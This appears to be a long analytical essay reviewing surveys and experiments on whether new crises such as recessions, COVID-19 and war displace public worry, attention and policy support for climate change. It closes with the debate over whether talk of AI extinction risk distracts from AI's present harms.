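Whitmarsh (2011), in *Scepticism and uncertainty about climate change*, compared two representative postal surveys of the British public, from 2003 and 2008. People were about as uncertain about climate change in 2008 as in 2003, but twice as many thought claims about it were exaggerated. Whitmarsh suggested three possible reasons: a finite pool of worry, motivated reasoning (believing what suits you), and confirmation bias (noticing evidence for what you already think).

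Later papers cite this as a sign that the recession displaced concern about the climate, but it is weak evidence for that. The surveys were five years apart and Britain's recession only began in 2008, so much of the doubling may have come before it. Thinking that campaigners exaggerate is also not the same as worrying less, though one can lead to the other.

American polls track the recession more closely. Aton (2020), in *Skepticism soared during the last recession. Will it again?*, reports that nearly half of respondents to Gallup's annual poll in 2010 thought reports of global warming were exaggerated. That was 15 points more than in 2007, and the figure didn't return to its earlier level until 2016. Scruggs and Benegal (2012) found that concern fell with the economy in both the United States and Europe. Wardana (2023), in *The influence of COVID attitudes on environmental concern*, lists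 their paper among half a dozen that link recessions to weaker environmental attitudes. A major finding of this research is that people give the environment a lower priority as unemployment rises. Wardana interprets this as a shift in priorities, since people who may lose their jobs can care about the environment as much as ever and still want the government to deal with jobs first.

The economists Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen measured concern using Google searches between 2004 and 2010. They concluded that recessions raise interest in unemployment and reduce interest in climate change. Searches measure attention better than worry, though, and in their survey data unemployed Americans were as concerned about climate change as employed ones, according to an article in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future. If money troubles reduced worry about the climate,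 the unemployed should have been less worried.

Matto Mildenberger and Anthony Leiserowitz published a more demanding test in 2017, using interviews with the same 1,000 or so Americans in 2008 and 2011. As Aton describes it, they found no significant sign that falling house prices, local unemployment or personal losses in the recession had weakened people's views on climate. Support for climate policy did fall among people whose member of Congress had voted against environmental measures. Mildenberger attributes this to voters taking cues from politicians. In 2008 Republicans supported the climate policies of their presidential candidate, John McCain, but by the end of 2009 they were citing "Climategate", a leak of climate scientists' emails, as evidence of a hoax.

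This design compares Americans hit hard by the recession with those hit lightly, so it can't detect a drop in climate concern that both groups shared. The national unemployment rate was in the news every month and could have frightened people even in towns that were doing fine. Gallup's timeline also slightly supports the economic explanation, because scepticism had faded by 2016, when unemployment was back to about its pre-recession level but most Republican leaders still opposed climate policy.

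In April 2020, with another recession starting, Leiserowitz told Aton that climate attitudes would probably hold steady even as voters' attention moved to the economy. Kahn expected the pandemic to distract people at first, but also to make frightening scenarios easier to imagine.

### The pandemic

Evensen and colleagues surveyed 2,777 people in the UK in April 2019. In June 2020, after about three months of lockdown, 1,858 of them answered the same questions again. Answers to three of the four questions about how serious climate change is didn't change significantly, while the rating of how serious it is for "you and your family" fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale.

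Evensen and colleagues report that fall as a Cohen's *d* of 0.09, which means it was 0.09 times the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers vary. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random answer from 2019 would be higher than a random answer from 2020 about 52.5% of the time, only slightly more than the 50% expected if nothing had changed.

The panel was big enough that a large drop in concern would have been very hard to miss. On one question about whether climate change is real, a shift of 0.07 points was statistically significant. Answers to four of the five questions of that kind shifted very slightly, all towards more belief in man-made climate change. When asked which was the bigger threat to the UK's future, 43% of respondents chose COVID-19 and 42% chose climate change. For the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

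The 14 months between the surveys were also full of climate news, including school strikes, the Extinction Rebellion protests, wildfires in Australia and Britain's net-zero law. This news could have raised concern while the pandemic lowered it. Evensen and colleagues found no significant correlation between having heard about such events and changes in people's ratings. This helps only a little, since people who hadn't heard about the Australian wildfires are an unusual comparison group. The surveys also measured seriousness and belief rather than worry, and a person can worry less about climate change while still rating it as very serious.

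Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022) measured worry itself in *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a 'finite pool of worry'*. In a Norwegian panel, 7,998 people rated their worry about climate change from 1 to 5 in January 2020, before the virus reached Norway, and again in January 2021. Average worry fell slightly, from 3.48 to 3.39 in the full samples, which include people who answered only once. Even if the pandemic caused that whole fall, and raised worry about disease by only one point on a similar scale, the displacement rate would be 0.09.

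Worry about the virus probably didn't cause any of the decline in climate worry. A subsample of 2,065 people also rated their worry about catching the virus and about a relative catching it. If worry about COVID-19 was displacing worry about the climate, the people who worried most about infection should have lost the most climate worry, but the two were unrelated. The age pattern doesn't fit either. Only people born before 1980 became significantly less worried about the climate, yet younger Norwegians were no less worried about the virus than most older Norwegians.

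People could still have a finite pool of worry despite this evidence. Gregersen and colleagues measured worry about infection only once, after several waves of the disease, when people may have grown numb to it. Few respondents worried much about catching the virus themselves, so this worry had little capacity to displace others. Norwegians may also have worried about things the survey left out, such as their jobs. But the fall in climate worry may equally be normal fluctuation. According to the research news site Science Norway, between 40% and 50% of the panel said they were worried or very worried about the climate throughout eight years of surveys, and Gregersen and colleagues cite later polls in which Norwegian climate worry hit a record high.

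Wardana mentions three papers that report a decline in environmental attitudes in some European countries during the first year of the pandemic.

### People who worry about everything

*Climate change worry in the times of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Stefkovics, Ágoston and colleagues, 2024) reports that concern about climate change rose strongly between 2016 and 2021 in national surveys from 28 European countries, including a slight rise during the pandemic. People who were more afraid of COVID-19 also worried more about the climate. These results look like the opposite of a finite pool of worry. The researchers concluded that one fear reinforces the other, as affect generalisation predicts.

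A correlation between worries about two threats doesn't show on its own whether one worry affects the other. Some people worry about most things and others about hardly anything, so the two worries tend to go together even if neither affects the other. Gregersen and colleagues saw this in Norway, where worry about a relative catching the coronavirus had a correlation of about 0.2 with worry about climate change, but almost none with how much that worry had changed. *Risk Perception of the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* reports a similar link between people's emotional response to the pandemic and how they rated the risk from climate change.

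An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Ada worries a lot about everything and Ben doesn't. They rate their worries out of 10 before and during a pandemic:

| | Climate worry before | COVID-19 worry during | Climate worry during |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |

Suppose that neither of them worried about COVID-19 beforehand and that the pandemic caused both falls in climate worry. The displacement rate is then 1/8 for Ada and 0.5/4 for Ben, which is 0.125 for each. But a pollster who interviews them only during the pandemic finds that Ada is more afraid of the virus than Ben and also more worried about the climate, and may conclude that fear of the virus makes people worry about the climate. Polling both of them before and during the pandemic would reveal the mistake, because Ada, who fears the virus more, also lost more of her climate worry. Gregersen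 and colleagues looked for this pattern and didn't find it.

The same reasoning makes the finding about Argentine farmers a bit more impressive than it first seems. People who tend to worry about everything push correlations between worries up, yet the farmers' worries about politics and the climate were still negatively correlated.

Wardana's own analysis covers 18 countries, mostly between April and June 2020. In some of them, but not all, people who were more afraid of COVID-19 were also more concerned about the environment. If these correlations arose only because some people worry about most things, one might expect to find them in nearly every country. But the survey question was whether looking after nature is important, and even a very calm person can believe that it is.

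Panels remove the stable differences between Ada and Ben, but they can't separate the effects of everything that happened between two interviews. Norwegians could have become less worried about the climate because of the virus, the economy or the end of the big school strikes. Researchers can partly separate these causes by comparing people whom a crisis hit to different degrees, as Mildenberger and Leiserowitz did, but that again misses any effect that everyone shares.

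### War

*Climate Change Worry before and during the Russo-Ukrainian War* (Stefkovics, 2025) compares two waves of a survey covering all 27 EU countries, one from January 2022, just before the invasion, and the next from that autumn. Worry about climate change rose in 19 countries, stayed the same in 8 and fell in none.

That is hard to reconcile with the war greatly reducing worry about climate change. However, the summer between the two waves was Europe's hottest on record at the time, and the heat could have raised fear of climate change by more than the war lowered it. Fear rose slightly less in countries closer to the fighting, and Stefkovics suggests this is probably because they face more risk from the war. This small difference is in the direction that a finite pool of worry predicts, but much of the worst heat was in western Europe, far from the fighting, so the weather might explain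 it too.

If war reduces worry about climate change, the effect should be greatest among people living through a war. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) uses a telephone survey of 2,014 adults in government-controlled Ukraine, conducted in September and October 2023. Respondents rated how worried they were about personally experiencing bad weather related to climate change in the next three years. They also rated the war's effect on their lives from 0 to 10, and 52% chose 10, meaning their lives had changed completely.

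People who answered 10 on the war question had 2.35 times the odds of high rather than low climate concern compared with those who answered 0 to 5, after adjusting for age, sex, region and whether they lived in a town. People who answered 6 to 9 did not differ significantly from those who answered 0 to 5.

Błaszczyk and Dyczek write that the hardest-hit people were 2.353 times more likely to be highly concerned, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The odds here are the number of people with high concern divided by the number with low concern, and a ratio of odds exaggerates the difference in likelihood when high concern is common. In their table, 584 of the 1,052 hardest-hit people (56%) were highly concerned, compared with 194 of the 444 least affected (44%), so the hardest-hit were about 1.3 times as likely to be highly concerned.

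The problem of general worriers is worse here because everyone in the hardest-hit group chose the top of the scale. Some people give extreme answers to everything, so they would also tend to say they were very worried about the weather. This would produce an effect only at the maximum score, which is what Błaszczyk and Dyczek found.

It is also unclear what the respondents were worried about. Only 33% of adults under 30 were highly concerned, compared with 62% of people aged 70 or over. (These figures come from the paper's table, which is clear, though its text states the reverse.) Young people usually worry more about climate change than old people do, so respondents may have been thinking about how badly a cold spell or a heatwave would hurt them when the war had already made their lives precarious. The destruction of the Kakhovka dam a few months earlier had flooded towns along the lower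 Dnipro, and Błaszczyk and Dyczek accept that people may not have separated wartime damage to the environment from climate change. They also have no data from before the war, so they can't show that anyone's concern rose.

By contrast, *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, cites evidence that worry about climate change falls during armed conflict, but calls the evidence for a finite pool of worry mixed.

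### Smog in Nanjing

Air pollution isn't an existential risk, and people can see and smell it, but like climate change it is a slow environmental threat that a sudden crisis might push aside. For *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* (2026), Liu, Bi and colleagues interviewed 508 residents of Nanjing, in eastern China, in 2018 and 2019, then surveyed 500 others online in the second half of 2022. The second group thought smog was less dangerous to their health. They were also more willing to accept any given concentration of fine particles, which suggests that cleaner air doesn't fully explain the difference.

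Liu and colleagues interpret this as support for a finite pool. They considered two other explanations, that the air had improved and that people trusted the government more. Both had happened, but neither a person's estimated exposure to pollution nor their trust in the government predicted how dangerous they thought smog was.

The exposure test is weaker than it looks because residents within each wave breathed fairly similar air, so their estimated exposure differed largely because of their sex, body weight and hours spent outdoors. Few people consider their body weight when judging the danger of smog. Even if the whole city had noticed that the skies had cleared, this method would have had trouble detecting it. The change from face-to-face interviews to an online form may also have affected the answers, although Liu and colleagues checked that the questions worked similarly in both waves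 and reweighted the samples.

The World Risk Poll asks people in over 100 countries to name the greatest risk to their safety in daily life. Between 2019 and 2021, the share naming a health risk rose from 14.7% to 19.6%, while the share naming pollution fell from 0.62% to 0.38%. Because respondents could name only one risk, the smaller share doesn't show that anyone worried less about pollution. In low-income countries, the share naming environmental risks fell the most, but the share naming health risks didn't rise, so other risks must have taken their place.

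Liu and colleagues also cannot tell whether people had no capacity left to worry about smog or sensibly decided that it mattered less than a deadly virus. Weber's study of farmers did not settle this question either.

### Is climate change a permanent member of the pool?

Evensen and colleagues suggested that the hypothesis could still hold despite their results, because climate change may have become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry in the decade after the recession, at least in the UK. This is somewhat plausible. Attitudes tend to become more stable as people get to know a subject, and the people whose worry held up in Norway were those born since 1980, who grew up hearing about climate change.

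The idea that some threats are permanent members of the pool came after the result. If worry about a threat falls in a crisis, the pool is finite, and if it doesn't fall, the threat was a permanent member. Testing the claim requires specifying the permanent members in advance. Smog in Nanjing would have been an obvious candidate, because it had been part of daily life for years, but if Liu and colleagues are right, worry about it fell anyway.

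If people have a limited amount of worry, those with a lasting worry about the climate should have had less to spare for COVID-19, a possibility that Gregersen and colleagues raise. But in their data and in the 28-country surveys, people who worried more about one also worried more about the other, although the presence of people who worry about most things could be masking the effect. The evidence from the recession was so weak that there may be no change to explain.

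If the idea is right, newer worries should be easier to displace than older ones. A crisis that reduced worry about AI but not about climate change would be much better evidence for permanent members than anything from the pandemic.

### Mild shocks and severe ones

Błaszczyk and Dyczek propose that both hypotheses may be right under different conditions. A brief or mild crisis might drain worry from other threats. A long or severe one might destroy people's assumption that the world is safe, and so make them more alert to every danger. The surveys since 2020 vary enough in length and severity to give this a rough check:

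| Crisis and place | Time since it began | Worry or perceived risk | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, UK | About 3 months of lockdown | Climate: almost unchanged | Evensen and colleagues |
| COVID-19, Norway | About 10 months | Climate: slightly lower | Gregersen and colleagues |
| War in Ukraine, seen from the EU | Over 6 months | Climate: higher or unchanged | Stefkovics |
| War in Ukraine, inside the country | 19-20 months | Climate: higher among the hardest hit | Błaszczyk and Dyczek |
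| COVID-19, Nanjing | Over 2 years | Smog: lower | Liu and colleagues |

The findings from the EU and Nanjing don't fit the proposal. For most people in the EU the war was a fairly mild shock, yet fear of climate change rose. Nanjing had lived with the pandemic for more than two years, yet worry about smog was lower. The Ukrainian survey also gives little support to the proposal's claim about mild shocks, which implies that moderately affected people should worry less about the climate than the least affected. In the raw figures, 40% of the moderately affected were highly concerned, against 44% of the least affected. But after adjustment for age and other factors, the difference was in the opposite direction and wasn't statistically significant.

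The evidence that duration matters is slightly better than the evidence that severity does. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets (2025)* reports that tweets about climate change expressed less fear and anxiety during surges of COVID-19, and that this link was strongest in 2020 and weakened over the next two years. But different people may tweet about the climate during a surge than in a quiet month. What people post also depends on what has their attention, and Sisco, Constantino and colleagues found that attention to climate change could fall during the pandemic without a fall in worry.

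All of these crises were far bigger than anything a campaign about existential risk could produce. A lockdown or an invasion disrupts daily life in a way that a campaign about AI or asteroids does not. If a pandemic lowered worry about the climate in Britain and Norway by at most a tenth of a point, such a campaign would presumably lower it by less. This inference fails if mild shocks reduce worry about other threats more than severe ones do, but so far there is very little evidence of that.

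## Does a new threat displace attention to an older one, and support for acting on it?

Attention to climate change fell during the COVID-19 pandemic on nearly every measure researchers tried, from surveys to newspaper counts. The evidence is less clear on how much of the fall the pandemic caused, and on whether people also became less willing to act on climate change.

### Surveys in six cities

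Sisco, Constantino and colleagues tested the finite pool of worry and the finite pool of attention together. *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), an early summary of the project, describes about 15,000 survey responses collected from residents of Beijing, Shanghai, Milan, Rome, Dallas and New York between December 2019 and August 2020. The team also gathered 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles, and surveyed a representative sample of 5,000 Americans in April 2020.

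Sisco and colleagues used survey answers from people in six cities about how much they worried about climate change, thought about it and discussed it. They checked whether the answers changed with the daily number of COVID-19 cases, and concluded that attention to climate change fell as COVID-19 spread, but worry about it did not.

The effects in the preprint were very small, though the published figures may differ. If the logarithms are natural, the coefficients in the supplement to *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* imply that a thousandfold rise in daily cases was associated with a fall of about 0.07 points in how much people thought about climate change. Worry rose by about the same amount, and discussion didn't change significantly. For comparison, people in Dallas thought about climate change 0.43 points less than people in Beijing with similar incomes, education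 and politics.

The model also includes a steady drift over time, which makes the result for worry less reassuring. Worry, thought and discussion about the climate each fell by about 0.001 points a day. Over nine months that adds up to between 0.1 and 0.4 points (the published figures are too rounded to be more precise), which is more than the effect of the cases. The model treats this decline as separate from the pandemic, but the pandemic was growing in much of the world during those months and could have caused some of it. The surveys therefore show only that, after allowing for a gradual decline, people didn't worry less about the climate when there were more cases.

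On social media and in the news, each additional unit of attention to COVID-19 in a week was associated with about 0.01 units less for climate change. If both topics are measured in the same units, as they appear to be, COVID-19 displaced at most about one unit of climate attention for every 100 it gained. Attention to terrorism also fell, but attention to the economy and unemployment rose, presumably because stories about lockdowns are partly about jobs. In Zhu's study, the recession similarly gained attention from coverage of competing issues.

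### Tweets, links and newspapers

Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022) reports that Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh, political scientists at Stony Brook University, analysed nearly 19 million tweets about climate change. Dunaief's *COVID woes reduced the level of climate change concerns, SBU study says* puts the yearly totals at 8 million in 2019, 5.6 million in 2020 and 5.3 million in 2021. Twitter gained users over those years, so the share of all tweets that were about climate change fell even more.

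Smirnov and Hsieh also compared individual days. Every thousand new American Covid cases was associated with about 40 fewer climate tweets, and every thousand new deaths with about 3,300 fewer. The United States recorded roughly 20 million cases and 350,000 deaths in 2020. At those rates, the cases would account for a drop of about 800,000 tweets, or the deaths for a drop of about 1.2 million. Cases and deaths are two measures of the same pandemic, so the two estimates shouldn't be added together. The actual drop was 2.4 million, so the daily pattern explains between a third and a half of it.

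The pandemic could have caused the rest of the fall in climate tweets in ways that case counts don't measure. In March 2020 few Americans had tested positive, but the pandemic already dominated conversation. It may also be that 2019, the year of the largest school strikes, had an unusually high number of climate tweets, and that the number would have fallen anyway.

Attention to climate change fell more sharply on Facebook. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, used counts of all the links that Americans shared on the site from August 2019 to December 2020. Until 23 March 2020, links mentioning climate change or global warming made up 0.25% of the total on a typical day. From then until early August they made up 0.05%, a fall of 80%. The number of climate links also fell, so the drop in share wasn't just the result of pandemic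 links increasing the total.

Climate links then briefly recovered in the autumn, during record wildfires, most strongly in the western states, even though the country had far more COVID-19 cases than in March. A fixed trade-off, in which more COVID-19 always means less attention to climate, can't easily explain this. Hilgartner and Bosk's view that a problem needs drama to stay in a public arena fits better, because the fires were dramatic and the virus was no longer new.

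Pearman and colleagues (2021), cited in *Lost in between crises* (Ekinci and Van Lange, 2023), found that climate coverage also fell substantially across newspapers in 50 countries in early 2020, as COVID-19 increasingly dominated the news. Spisak and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether editors first published fewer climate stories for people to share on social media, or people first lost interest and editors responded.

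There is also a dispute about whether tweets can reveal worry. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* found less fearful language in climate tweets during surges in COVID-19, and treats this as evidence that worry fell as well as attention. Its analysis of nearly 24 million posts accounts for climate news, hurricanes, wildfires and the 2020 American election. The surveys still seem the better evidence, because they include people who have stopped tweeting.

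### Two ways to count the same loss

Evensen and colleagues, whose survey found almost no change in British views of climate change, also counted words in almost 124 million tweets sent from the UK. The share of tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% between March 2019 and February 2020 to 0.064% between March and August 2020. In the later period, 1.511% contained "covid", a word coined in February 2020.

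The first calculation divides what climate lost by what it had before. The second divides the same loss by what COVID-19 gained:

$$\frac{0.145-0.064}{0.145} = \frac{0.081}{0.145} \approx 56\% \qquad\qquad \frac{0.081}{1.511} \approx 0.05$$

A climate campaigner would care most about the 56% fall in climate's share of British Twitter. A displacement rate of 0.05 means that for every 100 tweets COVID-19 gained, climate lost about 5, and the other 95 came from topics such as football and television. This rate assumes that COVID-19 caused the whole fall in climate's share.

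The two numbers are so far apart because climate was a small topic to begin with. Even if nobody had mentioned it after February 2020, the displacement rate would have been only 0.145/1.511, or just under 0.1. A small cause can therefore lose almost all of its attention to a large new threat while the displacement rate stays close to zero.

If COVID-19 had taken the same proportion from every topic, climate would have lost 1.5% of its share of tweets, falling from 0.145% to 0.143%. The actual loss was 37 times as large. Part of the gap arises because the 1.5% counts only tweets containing "covid", and many tweets about the pandemic used "coronavirus" or "lockdown" instead. But even if pandemic tweets made up 15% of the total, ten times the count for "covid", a proportional loss would have left climate at 0.123%, nearly twice its actual share. So either the pandemic displaced a larger proportion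 of tweets about climate than about most other topics, or something else reduced climate tweets at the same time.

Neither calculation can show which, because both only compare a period before with a period after. Ordinary monthly variation is an unlikely explanation for the fall, because the lowest monthly share before the pandemic (0.104%) was higher than the highest after it began (0.085%). But the earlier year included the school strikes and the Extinction Rebellion protests, and its highest monthly share was 0.232%. If half of the fall would have happened without the virus, the displacement rate was about 0.03.

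Lockdown also stopped the marches that people had been tweeting about. That part of the loss counts as crowding out because the pandemic caused it, but it did not result from a limit on how much people can attend to.

### Fuel taxes and competing crises

People can think about a problem less and still want their government to act on it. In April 2022, two months after Russia invaded Ukraine, a YouGov survey with the European University Institute included an experiment on this with more than 21,000 people in 17 European countries. Some read a short statement about the climate crisis, others read one that also mentioned COVID-19 or Russian aggression, and a control group read a neutral sentence. Everyone then said whether they supported taxes on fossil fuels.

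In the control group, about 28% supported the taxes. Among those who read only about climate change, support was almost 12 points higher, at around 40%. When the statement also mentioned COVID-19 or Russia, support was only about 30%, so mentioning another crisis removed roughly 10 of the 12 points. A fifth group read that the harm from climate change might be far off and uncertain, which reduced support much less, to around 37%.

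The researchers concluded that the other crises distracted people from the climate, and did not simply make them more worried about the cost. Russia's invasion had raised energy prices, so if cost were the reason, mentioning Russia should have reduced support more than mentioning COVID-19. Poorer people should also have reacted more strongly than richer ones, but neither happened.

Two features of the experiment make that conclusion less certain. The statements described the other crises in relation to the climate crisis, so readers could have taken the comparison as a hint about which crisis mattered more. And no group read about COVID-19 or Russia without climate change, so the experiment can't show whether another crisis lowers people's existing support. The 30% was no lower than the control group's 28%, so the other crises only removed a gain that the researchers had just created.

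The climate statement may also have worked by telling people what the tax was for. The question didn't mention climate change, and a driver asked about "fuel taxes" may think only of the price of petrol. The statement raised support about as much among people who already named climate change as one of their country's most pressing issues as it did among everyone else. If it had worked only by reminding people of climate change, it should have had less effect on the first group. Adding another crisis may therefore have weakened an argument for the tax without making anyone care less about the climate.

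### Germans imagine the autumn

In the same month, a different experiment found no loss of support at all. Rinscheid and Koos (2023), in *War and pandemic do not jeopardize Germans' willingness to support climate measures*, asked 5,438 Germans to imagine one of four situations in the coming autumn:

- The war intensifies, Russia stops all deliveries of raw materials, and the prices of gas, electricity and food rise drastically.
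- A new variant makes the pandemic much worse, and the government restricts freedoms in every area of life.
- Both of these happen.
- The war is over and the pandemic is mostly contained.

The participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how willing they personally were to bear higher costs and to give up freedoms to mitigate climate change. On average they were more willing to give up freedoms (3.9) than money (3.2).

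People who imagined the war getting worse were no less willing to accept costs or give up freedoms than people who imagined both crises over. Those who imagined a worse pandemic were slightly more willing, by 0.13 points for costs and 0.15 for freedoms. For those who imagined both crises together, the increases were 0.13 and 0.22. Among people who imagined new pandemic restrictions, the increase in willingness to give up freedoms came mainly from those who trusted the government or were already very concerned about climate change.

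These gains are small, and the two for costs were barely statistically significant. The evidence against a large loss is stronger. A fall as big as the one in the fuel-tax experiment would be almost 0.4 points on this scale, and the margins of error were about 0.12 points either way, so Rinscheid and Koos would very probably have detected it.

### A threat, a door and a donation

Both of those experiments recorded what people said they would support. Ekinci and Van Lange also offered people a chance to give money. They note that the only earlier experimental test of the finite pool of worry they knew of, a study of Argentine farmers, had just 14 participants. In May 2021 they had 402 British adults read either a gloomy article about COVID-19 or an article about the history of doors. Those who read about COVID-19 also wrote down what worried them most about the pandemic, while the others wrote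 about what they would look for when buying a door.

The treatment worked. The COVID-19 group rated their anxiety at 47 out of 100, compared with 36 in the other group. Participants then decided how much of a possible £10 bonus to give to an environmental charity that works on climate change. The COVID-19 group offered 5p more on average, with an uncertainty range from 56p less to 65p more. The groups' intentions to act in environmentally friendly ways didn't differ significantly either. A similar experiment with 400 other people found no effect on help for refugees.

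People who were more anxious offered more to the climate charity. But this is a correlation, and people who worry about many things may be more generous to charities that work on worrying problems.

### Why the experiments disagree

The country and date can't explain much of the disagreement between the first two experiments, because Germany was one of the 17 countries and both took place in April 2022. The comparison groups and the questions differed more:

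| Experiment | Comparison group | What people were asked for | Effect of the other crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel taxes, 17 countries | Read only about climate change | Support for fuel taxes, with no mention of the climate | About 10 points less support |
| Rinscheid and Koos | Imagined that both crises were over | Costs and freedoms, to mitigate climate change | None, or slightly more willingness |
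| Ekinci and Van Lange | Read about doors | A donation to mitigate climate change | None detected |

In the German experiment, even the comparison group thought about the war and the pandemic, by imagining them ending. If merely mentioning another crisis distracts people, comparing the four groups can't reveal the effect, because all of them were distracted. Rinscheid and Koos deliberately left out a neutral group because both crises were so prominent that they couldn't know what such a group would be thinking about. That was reasonable, but it means they tested whether a *worse* crisis reduces willingness to act on the climate, whereas the fuel-tax experiment tested whether mentioning a crisis does.

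This can't be the whole explanation, since Ekinci and Van Lange found no loss even though they had a group that read nothing about a crisis. The wording of the questions probably matters more. Both experiments that found no loss told all participants, as they made their choice, that the sacrifice was for the climate. The fuel-tax question left people to connect the tax to the climate themselves, and another crisis could distract them from doing so. If so, a competing threat reduces support more for measures whose purpose isn't obvious than for those that name the risk. An experiment could test this by asking half of its participants about "fuel taxes" and the other half about "fuel taxes to limit climate change".

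Most of the other evidence from the pandemic suggests no loss of concern or support. Experiments and a panel survey in the United States and Canada found no sign that COVID-19 crowded out concern about climate change, and participants preferred recovery plans that included climate action. *Acceptance of climate-oriented policy measures under the COVID-19 crisis* (Engler, Groh and colleagues, 2021) found that German support for climate measures during the first peak of infections was about the same as before, although people's economic concerns affected it. In the preprint by Sisco and colleagues, people who worried more about COVID-19 supported climate policies more, especially in the United States, but as with the surveys of worry, this may be because some people worry more in general.

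An experiment lasting a few minutes may also fail to capture the effects of years of high prices. In 2026 Clean Energy Wire reported that fewer Germans were ready to accept economic losses for the sake of the climate, after a long period of weak growth and expensive energy. Support for climate action in general remained high, and an extremely hot summer had put the subject firmly back on the agenda. Germans could be giving the climate more attention while becoming less willing to accept losses for it, which a theory about attention alone wouldn't predict.

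### Has AI pushed climate change out of the news?

News coverage of climate change has fallen steeply while AI has become one of the biggest stories in the world. The Media and Climate Change Observatory (MeCCO) counts climate stories in newspapers worldwide. Its 2025 total was 14% below that of 2024 (University of Colorado Boulder, *Climate change media coverage fell 14% in 2025*, 2026) and 38% below the 2021 peak (*Media shied away from climate coverage in 2025 despite increased reader interest*, 2026). Coverage in the first half of 2026 was almost a third lower than a year earlier (MeCCO, *It reads like satire*, 2026).

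Simon's *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0* (2026) compared coverage of AI and climate change in a database of more than 1,600 English-language news outlets. AI coverage surged in 2025 and hovered around 10% of the total, while climate change "barely broke through". Truthdig's *Climate Coverage Plunges, Though Crisis More Dire Than Ever* (2026) reports that the share of American online news stories containing the phrase "climate change" fell from 2.4% in 2021 to 1.3% in 2025.

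Even on generous assumptions, AI could have competed with climate change for news coverage only to a limited extent. Suppose that AI's share of American news rose by just 5 percentage points between 2021 and 2025, and that this caused the whole 1.1-point fall in climate change's share. The displacement rate would be 1.1/5, or 0.22, so nearly four-fifths of AI's added coverage would have come from other subjects. As with the British tweets, though, that rate would be compatible with climate change losing almost half of its coverage.

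Counts of mentions are also a poor measure of whether news about one threat displaces news about another. A story about the electricity that data centres use may mention both AI and climate change, and so add to both counts. A business story may mention AI only once, in its last paragraph. Neither story necessarily replaced one about climate change.

The timing in 2026 doesn't fit AI very well either. If AI stayed at around 10% of coverage, as Simon found, it wasn't taking any more space than before, yet climate coverage kept falling. Climate coverage then rose by 8% in May and 14% in June, with no sign that AI had retreated. (The two counts cover different outlets, so this comparison is rough, and editors could also react to AI's rise with a delay.)

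It is at least as plausible that war and politics displace climate coverage. In March 2026, during fighting around the Strait of Hormuz, climate coverage was 38% lower than in March 2025, according to MeCCO's *The fog of war emanating from the Trump administration* (2026). Newsrooms have also lost climate reporters, which reduces climate coverage whatever else is in the news. Nieman Reports' *What Is Happening to Climate Journalism?* (2026) describes a wave of layoffs that threatens climate reporting, and Covering Climate Now's *A burning house a quiet media a silenced majority* (2026) reports that the *Washington Post* "gutted its climate team" as part of wider cuts.

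The decline in coverage doesn't seem to have come from the public losing interest. *Media shied away from climate coverage in 2025* reports that readers' interest was rising, while Reuters Institute's *Climate change and news audiences report 2025* (2025) found engagement with climate information stagnant across eight countries. Puel (2026), in *La planète brûle. Les médias regardent ailleurs*, observes that worry about the climate grew as coverage fell. Sisco and colleagues found the same split between attention and worry during the pandemic, although in this case the attention that fell was the media's.

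A better test would check whether, in the days after a major AI announcement, climate stories fell more at outlets that covered it than at outlets that ignored it. Without such a test, the 2025 and 2026 figures are compatible with AI having displaced a fair amount of climate coverage or almost none.

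## Does talk of extinction by AI distract from the harm AI does now?

Critics who say that talk of extinction by AI distracts from the harm AI does now mostly study problems such as biased algorithms, faked images and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, trace the claim to a 2016 article by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* also said that stories about superintelligence, though important, might distract from more pressing issues. The claim became a public dispute in 2023, after prominent researchers and company heads signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

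### What the critics said in 2023

That June, *Nature* ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". One of its two main complaints was that the image of an all-powerful machine makes countries race to build it, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The other was that doomsday talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. The AI Now Institute, a New York organisation that studies the social consequences of AI, republished the passage containing both complaints.

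Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), argued that other AI risks were as important as extinction and much more urgent. They wrote that if the signatories really believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should be shutting down their data centres. If the signatories thought the danger depended on another scientific breakthrough, the three argued, there was time to deal first with harm that people could already study and prevent. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), who work on AI ethics at Oxford, likewise urged people to notice when science fiction was "dressed up as science".

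Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said that playing down AI's existing harms draws money and legislative attention away from them. Blake Richards and three other AI researchers argued more broadly in *Noema* magazine that prioritising extinction by AI would probably distract from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They were among the few to explain how this would happen, saying that people have finite attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it.

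These critics were predicting at least four different things, and some could be true without the others:

- **Public concern:** people who hear about extinction worry less about present harm.
- **News coverage:** stories about extinction replace stories about present harm.
- **Regulation:** lawmakers spend their time on hypothetical systems and neglect existing ones.
- **Research money:** funders and researchers move from present harm to extinction.

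*Nature*'s two complaints don't establish any of the four. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, point out that investment in AI could grow while work on its present harms grows too. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains this more simply than fear of extinction does. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development.)

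### Price's reply

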